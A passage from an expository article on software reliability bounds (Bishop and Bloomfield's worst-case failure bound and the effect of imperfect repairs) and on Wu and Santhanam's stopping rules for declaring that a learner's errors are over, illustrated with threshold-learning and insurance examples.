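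For a further period of 100T, the guaranteed chance of survival drops to about 5%, and it tends to zero as the period grows. Yet a fault with any fixed rate has a positive chance of being found during T, in which case the system never fails again. The guarantee weakens because the worst fault for a longer period is a rarer one, which is less likely to appear during T. If there is only a 10% chance that the system has a fault at all, the guaranteed chance of survival never falls below 90%. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that it is difficult to argue convincingly for such a low chance of a fault.

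They compared the bound with failure data in an earlier paper. In an experiment with three separately written programs with 31 distinct faults, most times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum average. One was far shorter because engineers had introduced a fault while correcting another. For a telephone switch, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. For two well-known data sets from Musa, the average fluctuated widely and was sometimes below the minimum.

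These comparisons support the general shape of the bound more than its value as a forecast. For the experiment, Bishop and Bloomfield set F to the number of faults that testers eventually found. For the other systems, they assumed F was about one and a half times the number of faults already known. Before a system goes into service, F has to be estimated from other information, such as the size of the program. If more faults appear than estimated, the bound no longer holds. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they obtain a less pessimistic bound by assuming that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution.

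The bound also assumes that repairs work. If engineers need to see d failures before they can remove a fault, both the bound and the maximum total are d times as large. If each repair has a probability r of introducing one new fault, the expected total rises to F/(1 − r), or about 11.1 for ten initial faults and r = 0.1. If every repair introduces a new fault, failures never stop. Even with perfect repairs, engineers discover each catastrophic fault only after it has done irreversible harm.

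### Knowing that the last error has passed

Even if the number of errors is certain to be finite, the operators may never be able to tell when the last one has happened. Wu and Santhanam treat this as a separate problem in their work on prediction with finitely many mistakes. They ask for a stopping rule that uses the data so far to signal that the errors are over. The rule must almost surely give this signal at some point, and the probability of any later error must be below a chosen limit η.

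Some problems allow such a rule. One example is learning a threshold on the natural numbers from independent inputs, drawn from a distribution that gives every number positive probability. If the threshold is 20, the learner will eventually receive the number 19 with label 0 and the number 20 with label 1. These two examples determine the threshold, so the learner can then announce that it will make no more mistakes.

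An insurance problem shows how a rule can be impossible even when there is at most one error. Before each claim arrives, the insurer sets aside a reserve, and it fails if the claim is larger. Suppose either every claim is zero, or each claim independently equals a fixed amount m with probability 1/k and is otherwise zero. The insurer doesn't know k, m, or which case is true. If it reserves nothing until it sees a positive claim and reserves that amount from then on, it fails at most once.

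But suppose the insurer has seen only zeros and declares after n claims that it will not fail again. If k is much larger than n, the first n claims would very probably all be zero, even though a positive claim is certain to arrive later. Gradually increasing the reserve doesn't help, because m could be larger than anything the insurer will have set aside by the time that claim arrives. So no stopping rule works for every k and m. The operators of a system with a single hidden fault are in a similar position.

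Wu and Santhanam give the general condition for independent draws from one unknown distribution. For every η, it must be possible to divide the candidate models into countably many groups with two properties:

- For each group, some prediction method and some fixed round exist such that the probability of any error after that round is at most η, whichever model in the group is true.
- If the true model is in a group, the data can eventually confirm this, with only a small chance of a false confirmation.

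The learner can then wait for the data to confirm a group, switch to that group's method and announce a round after which errors are unlikely. The learner cannot do this in the insurance problem because of the model in which every claim is zero. No finite record can distinguish that model from models with very rare claims, and no single reserve is large enough for all of those models.

If the inputs are uniform, rational thresholds between 0 and 1 also fail the second requirement, even though a learner can limit itself to finitely many mistakes on each of them. The data so far always fit infinitely many other rational thresholds close to the true one, so no rule can reliably detect when the learner has made its last mistake.

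Wu and Santhanam (2021), in *Prediction with Finitely many Errors Almost Surely*, describe their characterisation as complete for independent draws from a fixed distribution, but leave the general case of dependent data open. Most learning systems that act fall under the open case because their actions influence what they observe next.

A learner can make a weaker announcement for a much wider range of problems. If inputs are independent, it can eventually declare, with any chosen confidence, that its current rule has an error probability below a fixed level ε. Wu and Santhanam prove this for essentially every rule that assigns labels 0 and 1 to points in space, including all the real thresholds for which finitely many mistakes cannot be guaranteed. But a learner that keeps using its current rule after the announcement may make mistakes forever.
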